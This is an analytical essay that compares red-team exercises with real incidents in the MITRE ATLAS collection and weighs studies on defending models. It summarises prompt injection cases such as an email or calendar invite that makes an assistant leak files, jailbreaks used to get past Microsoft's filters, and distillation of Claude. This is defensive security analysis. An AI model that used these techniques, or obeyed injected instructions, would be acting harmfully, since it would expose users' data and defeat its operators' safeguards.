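Only four of the 68 ATLAS case studies describe a real adversary who clearly affected someone by attacking a model. That is too few to establish how such attackers usually behave. But MITRE breaks each case into steps, so readers can compare the actions of criminals, spies and pranksters with those of researchers.

### Steps in exercises and incidents

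The first 39 records in MITRE ATLAS, release 2026.07 (CS0000 to CS0038), include 28 exercises and 11 incidents. Their procedures differ in several ways:

| Step in the procedure | Exercises (of 28) | Incidents (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied research on the target or on known attacks | 10 | 0 |
| Trained a proxy model or other copy | 6 | 0 |
| Tested the attack before going further | 7 | 0 |
| Used prompt injection | 10 | 0 |
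| Obtained ready-made software | 2 | 4 |
| Caused financial harm, or could have | 4 | 5 |

None of the 11 incidents involved an input calculated to fool a particular model. In six exercises, a program searched for such an input. The targets were the translation services, Proofpoint's filter, Kaspersky's detector, the face identification service and two Microsoft systems. The record for one of the Microsoft systems, the Azure service, doesn't describe the search, but MITRE files the step under the same technique as the optimized face patch. The closest incident is the VirusTotal case, where someone used a program to rewrite ransomware, but that program changed the code without checking it against any detector.

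The absence of proxy models from the incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If the six records with a copied model were scattered at random among the 39, the chance that none would be an incident is

$$\binom{28}{6} \Big/ \binom{39}{6} \approx 0.12$$

All six date from 2019 to 2021. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for the 11 exercises and five incidents from 2021 or earlier. Real attackers may well have trained fewer proxy models than researchers did, but 11 incidents are too few to tell.

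Researchers also seem to have moved away from training proxy models. None of the 17 exercises in this group from 2022 onward did so. Most of the later testers wrote text for a language model to read, which required no machine learning on their part. The apparent difference between researchers and criminals is therefore partly a difference between 2020 and later years.

The distillation campaigns against Claude are a counterexample from the later records. According to Anthropic, three companies collected about 16 million exchanges to train their own models. The Berkeley researchers needed about 4.5 million sentences to copy three English–German translation services. The companies wanted better products rather than a proxy for testing attacks, but their method was similar and the scale was larger than in any of the exercises.

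The use of prompt injection differs most between exercises and incidents. It is the main method in 25 of the 38 exercises since 2023, but among the 11 incidents from the same period, only Skynet is a clear attempt, and it failed on both models that Check Point tried. Storm-2139's customers used a related technique when they reworded prompts to get past Microsoft's filters, but they were giving the model their own instructions. The Amazon Q prompt is not a clear case either.

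### What an observer can see

The 28 exercises have a median of 7.5 steps and the 11 incidents a median of four. A researcher knows everything they did and has a reason to explain it, while an investigator may have only a log or a file, so the difference doesn't mean that real attacks are simpler.

Several rows of the table probably reflect this difference. No incident record lists research into the target as a step, but defenders can't see an attacker reading a paper. In the ID.me case, MITRE mentions that the fraudster found out which company California used for identity checks, but files this under a different technique. Real attackers surely test their methods too. The LLMjacking thieves checked whether their stolen keys worked, but MITRE recorded this as discovery.

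Ready-made software is easier to recognize than custom tools. Investigators found known tools in the LLMjacking and VirusTotal cases, and a suspect described the apps used in the Shanghai fraud. An attacker who wrote a private tool and deleted it afterwards might leave nothing for MITRE to list.

### Cheap methods

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded from their phishing logs that the attackers probably relied on simple guesses. Attackers in other incidents also used simple methods. Tay's users typed messages, Jaklitsch wore a wig, and the Shanghai gang bought portraits for about 30 yuan per person and animated them with an app.

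These attacks relied on software and took little effort from the attackers. The animation app did what would have been very hard to do by hand, ProKYC generates fake faces, and the LLMjacking thieves used a program to check keys in bulk. In each case, someone else had already done the difficult technical work, and the attacker only had to obtain the result.

Some attackers put in more effort. Storm-2139 wrote its own software to get prohibited images from Azure, and the SesameOp intruders used a backdoor that Microsoft had not seen before. The distillation campaigns needed about 24,000 accounts. These attackers either expected to use their tools many times or wanted something valuable enough to justify the effort. A company that sells access to a leading model should therefore expect more determined attackers than a website that uses selfies to verify identity.

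Low cost no longer distinguishes attackers' methods from researchers'. The calendar invitation used to attack Gemini costs nothing to send. Once researchers have found a working prompt, an attacker may need only to copy it, so cost does not explain why prompt injection is rare among the incidents.

### Ways in

The 18 incidents only partly support an argument security professionals often make, that AI systems are compromised through the same lapses as other software, such as exposed servers and leaked passwords. MITRE draws this lesson from the Clearview AI case, where it advises companies to limit access rights, require multi-factor authentication, and monitor their systems.

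| Way in | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Using the system, or giving it a deceptive input | VirusTotal, Shanghai, Tay, ID.me, phishing pages, ProKYC, Skynet, distillation |
| Exposed systems, weak settings, or leaked or stolen credentials | Clearview AI, ShadowRay, LLMjacking, Amazon Q, Storm-2139 |
| A package, model file or email that the victim trusted | PyTorch, Hugging Face, Postmark, LAMEHUG |
| Unknown | SesameOp |

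Ordinary security failures account for five of the 18 incidents, or nine if trusted but malicious files count. In eight others, the attacker did not need to break in. The Shanghai gang used the same registration platform as honest applicants, and anyone could send Tay a message.

How attackers got in seems to depend on what they wanted. Attackers seeking computing power or credentials usually exploited a weak setting, a leaked key or misplaced trust. Those who wanted to fool or copy a model mostly used it through its normal interface. Of the four clear attacks on a model, only Storm-2139's relied on leaked credentials. Better password security would have prevented much of the LLMjacking, but not the use of animated faces in Shanghai.

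The exercises are a poor guide to how attackers gain access, because many of them start with it. Lumia Security's test of chat apps assumed an attacker who was already on the victim's computer. Microsoft's and MITRE's red teams each used a valid account, and MITRE ATLAS doesn't record how either team got its account. An employer or customer can give a red team an account, which is a sensible way to save time when testing the model.

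### What attackers wanted

The evidence that attackers mostly want money is fairly good, at least for those in the collection. Twelve incidents clearly involved a real adversary:

| Main aim | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Money | Shanghai, ID.me, ShadowRay, LLMjacking, phishing pages, ProKYC, Storm-2139 |
| Training data for a competing model | Distillation |
| Espionage | SesameOp, LAMEHUG |
| Mischief | Tay |
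| Unknown | Postmark |

Some of these aims are inferred. Sysdig thought the LLMjacking thieves probably resold access, and the phishers' aim is an inference because nobody caught them. Storm-2139's sellers wanted money, and its customers wanted the images.

Some LLMjacking users, like the companies accused of distillation, apparently wanted models they could not simply buy, so "free use" is a less accurate description.

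The attackers' profits are mostly unknown. The ID.me fraud, which caused a loss of at least $3.4 million, is the only incident whose loss was established in a criminal case. The large figures for Shanghai, ShadowRay and LLMjacking don't measure what the attackers earned. In all four exercises that list financial harm, the harm is hypothetical.

Financial crime is also easier to find than spying. A benefits office eventually notices missing money, and a cloud customer sees the charges on its bill. By contrast, the SesameOp intruders had been in their victim's network for several months before Microsoft found the backdoor. The collection may therefore overstate the share of attackers who want money.

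### Two attempts to find patterns

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) looks for common patterns in 89 attack scenarios that it describes as "real-world": 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from academic papers. It matches each scenario to the tactics used and counts how often each tactic appears.

Most of the 89 did not contribute to those counts. A search for the word "attack" in AI Incident Database entries from 2018 to 2022 returned 64 results, or 60 without duplicates. Only 13 of those mentioned a tactic or technique that could be matched, and these 13 covered eight separate events. The table of tactics therefore covers 37 scenarios, one of which appears twice, as the ATLAS case on translation services and as the Berkeley paper behind it.

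AI Attack Staging, which includes training proxy models and preparing deceptive inputs, was the most common tactic. It appeared 30 times, ahead of Impact (21) and Resource Development (15). But dividing the scenarios by their source shows that staging was mainly something researchers did:

| Source | Scenarios with staging | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS exercises | 11 | 11 |
| Academic papers | 14 | 14 |
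| AI Incident Database | 4 | 8 |
| ATLAS incidents | 1 | 4 |

The only ATLAS incident with staging is the VirusTotal case, in which the uploader's purpose is unknown. Of the four from the AI Incident Database, two concern researchers' tests of Tesla's Autopilot. The other two are an Indian political propaganda tool and a $35 million bank theft that used a cloned voice. Tidjon and Khomh classify these last two as creating a proxy model, but neither attacker seems to have been imitating a target model to attack it. In the propaganda case, the researchers wrote only that the tool "may" have used a language model such as GPT-2.

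Tidjon and Khomh also conclude that attacks commonly begin with reconnaissance or staging. This describes a typical research paper well, since the researchers often start with a model they can already use, but it doesn't describe how the ShadowRay intruders or the Amazon Q attacker got in. A security team that relied on this finding to look for criminals could pay too much attention to proxy models and too little to exposed servers.

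Three years later, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic literature. The team used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract attack methods and vulnerabilities from more than 300 scientific articles.

Academic work makes up 59% of the 93 threats, compared with 38% of the 37 scenarios behind the earlier counts. At least 12 of the 26 ATLAS cases that Foundjem and colleagues describe as "real-world incidents" must have been exercises, because ATLAS had only 14 records labeled "incident" by the end of 2025.

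The study names several dominant methods, including automated jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), poisoning models that many parties train together, and hiding backdoors in image generators. Of these, only jailbreaking is the main method in an ATLAS incident, the Storm-2139 case, though all three may be among the most important subjects in the research literature. So the study is a better guide to what researchers think is possible than to what attackers have done. It also found threats that ATLAS did not cover, which could help MITRE choose techniques to add.

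Foundjem and colleagues also misclassify GPT-2. They list convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images, among the most common targets and give GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most modern language models, and the 2022 study had classified it correctly.

### Whether defenders need robust models

A robust model, one that an attacker can't easily fool, usually costs more to build and is less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies would do better to defend against attacks by changing the system around the model.

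They use a simple formula to compare the costs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. The two models cost the same when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The left side assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. On the right, the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Solving for $z$, with $r = c_a/c_n$, gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

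$$z = \frac{p\,r\,A}{1-p+p\,r}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is $pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of its inputs, the robust version would have to be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues report that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, which further weakens the case for robustness.

The result changes quickly as attacks become more costly to the company. If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model is worth having down to about 86.3% accuracy, before counting the cost of training. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this possibility with the example of a loan, where an honest borrower may return money paid by mistake but a criminal may move it abroad. The argument therefore depends on $p$ and $c_a$, which each company has to estimate for itself.

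They then examined eight cases, five of which are in ATLAS, and considered a robust model important in two:

| ATLAS case | What Raff and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Cylance | A robust model, because users can study the product |
| Clearview AI | A robust model as a second defense, after better protection of the data |
| Translation services | No special defense |
| Proofpoint | No special defense |
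| Shanghai | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |

The other three cases were a patterned hat sticker that hides a face from recognition software, a sound that fools voice verification, and Google's accusation that Bing copied its search results. They again preferred changing the system or saw no need for a defense.

The choice of cases limits the conclusion. The paper excludes ATLAS cases with no outside reference, which removed MITRE's printed-patch attack on a face identification service. A more robust face matcher might have helped there. The paper also excludes attacks carried out without machine learning, including the one on Tay. That exclusion works against the paper's own argument, since it notes that Microsoft could have curated what Tay learned and had someone review each update.

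The remedies are not always available. In Shanghai, officials had no legal basis for requiring shareholders to appear in person. Fingerprint checks would need a trusted sensor and a reliable record of whom each fingerprint belongs to. Without these, an attacker could inject false data, as the gang did with video.

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying abilities from Claude, even though all three build their own models. This counts against one part of Raff and colleagues' argument, their doubt that anyone would steal a model by querying it. They asked, "wouldn't it be easier to just build their own version?" and reasoned that a copy would never be better than the original and would always be behind it. But a company can do both, and a copy of a few valuable skills can be useful even if it is worse than the original.

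The remedy for distillation is also to add defenses outside the model rather than to make the model robust. Raff and colleagues recommend checking who a service's customers are and looking for odd behavior, such as a user who seems to live in France but requests many translations that don't involve French. Anthropic has responded similarly, with stricter account checks and better detection. Several prompt injection cases also support the general approach of Raff and colleagues. For example, Anthropic fixed the leak in Claude Code without relying on the model to recognize every trick.

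Raff and colleagues themselves list important exceptions. They advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to consider robustness now, because such targets attract well-funded attackers or offer large rewards. They also expect that as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacks on the model "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". In the antivirus tests from 2026, about 84% of altered files evaded detection, which suggests that some products may already be close to that point, although the tests covered only static scanning.

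### Who supplies the cases

MITRE can record only what someone finds and agrees to publish. Security companies carried out at least 27 of the 50 exercises in MITRE ATLAS. They have good reasons to publish, since a striking demonstration helps protect users and advertises the company. One blog, Embrace the Red, supplied five exercises, all prompt injections against chatbots or agents. A single researcher's interests can therefore noticeably change how common a technique appears.

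The incidents come from a narrow group as well. Seventeen of them name a reporter:

| Reporter | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Security companies | 8 |
| The owner or operator of the AI product, service or software | 6 |
| Microsoft's incident response team, working for another organization | 1 |
| Ant Group, a payments company | 1 |
| Ukraine's computer emergency response team | 1 |

None of the cases was reported by an ordinary business that bought an AI system and lost money because of it. Such a business may not know that the AI was at fault, and even if it does, it has little to gain from telling the public. ID.me reported the benefit fraud, but California's taxpayers bore the loss. Ant Group reported the fraud against the Shanghai authorities. MITRE's anonymous sharing scheme could fill some of this gap, but only for its members unless the cases later become public.

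The proportions also depend on the unit counted, because one record may cover a single file or millions of exchanges. Counting exchanges would make distillation almost the whole collection, and counting money lost would leave out espionage. No unit is neutral, so anyone who writes that "most attacks" use a certain method needs to specify what they are counting.

### How hidden attacks distort the picture

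Defenders are more likely to notice some methods than others, and this changes the mix of methods they see. If a share $P(m)$ of attacks uses method $m$, and defenders notice a fraction $d_m$ of those attacks, its share among the known attacks is

$$P(m \mid \text{noticed}) = \frac{P(m)\,d_m}{\sum_k P(k)\,d_k}$$

Suppose that 20% of attackers used calculated inputs and the rest used crude ones. If defenders noticed 5% of the calculated attacks and half of the crude ones, calculated attacks would make up only 2.4% of the known cases. A sample of 11 incidents would then have a 76% chance of containing no calculated attacks. These numbers are invented, and the true share could just as well be close to zero, since the incidents in ATLAS are compatible with both.

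A company can reduce this uncertainty for its own system. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of predictions, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be. As a rule of thumb, if a check of $n$ random predictions finds no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below $3/n$. With 3,000 clean predictions, the limit would be about 0.1%.

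Random checks work only if the people doing them can recognize an attack, and they may miss a rare attack on one valuable target. But unlike the phishing study, which sampled only pages that the detector was unsure about, they would also include pages that the detector had confidently and wrongly approved. Results from such checks at several companies would be better evidence of how attackers behave than many more case studies chosen by hand.

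### Evidence from outside ATLAS

The AI Incident Database covers AI failures of all kinds and draws heavily on news reports, so it favors events that interest journalists, while ATLAS favors events that interest security researchers. The eight events that Tidjon and Khomh took from the database include a pro-Russian disinformation network, a military drone in Libya, and poachers who evaded a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. They also include the theft of $50 million from the DAO, which was an investment fund run by code on a blockchain, not a machine learning system.

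Few of these were attacks on a model. In the bank theft, criminals used AI to deceive a person, and the disinformation network used fake accounts to deceive the public. ATLAS has relatively few such cases because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so on its own it would give a misleading picture of how criminals use AI.

Both databases indicate that detailed public accounts of real attacks on models are scarce. Tidjon and Khomh's search found only eight usable events among 60 results, and the search for the phishing study, which used narrower keywords, had found very few. Neither search was thorough, though, because a journalist might describe an evasion attack without using the word "evasion" or even "attack".

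Surveys of people who build AI systems help explain the scarcity. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. This is probably the same survey that found 25 of 28 companies lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Two other surveys, from 2021 and 2022, found that most practitioners were unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning. These surveys measured readiness and knowledge, so they don't show how often attacks happen. But staff who have never heard of data poisoning are likely to treat its effects as an ordinary fault.

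The surveys also predate the wide use of language models and agents, for which prompt injection is the main concern. Check Point's discovery of Skynet in June 2025 is direct evidence that someone outside a known research team had tried prompt injection. The malicious OpenClaw skills of early 2026 are less clear evidence, because criminals can easily put injected prompts in a skill but can also use one just to persuade a user to install ordinary malware.

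There is little sign so far of criminals using the attacks common in the recent exercises, such as stealing a company's files with an email to its AI assistant. Vendors fixed EchoLeak and several other flaws after researchers reported them, so criminals may have had little time to exploit them.

Victims would also find such thefts unusually hard to notice, as the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak demonstrations showed. The companies that run the assistants can best look for past attacks, because they may have records of what their models read and which addresses those models contacted.
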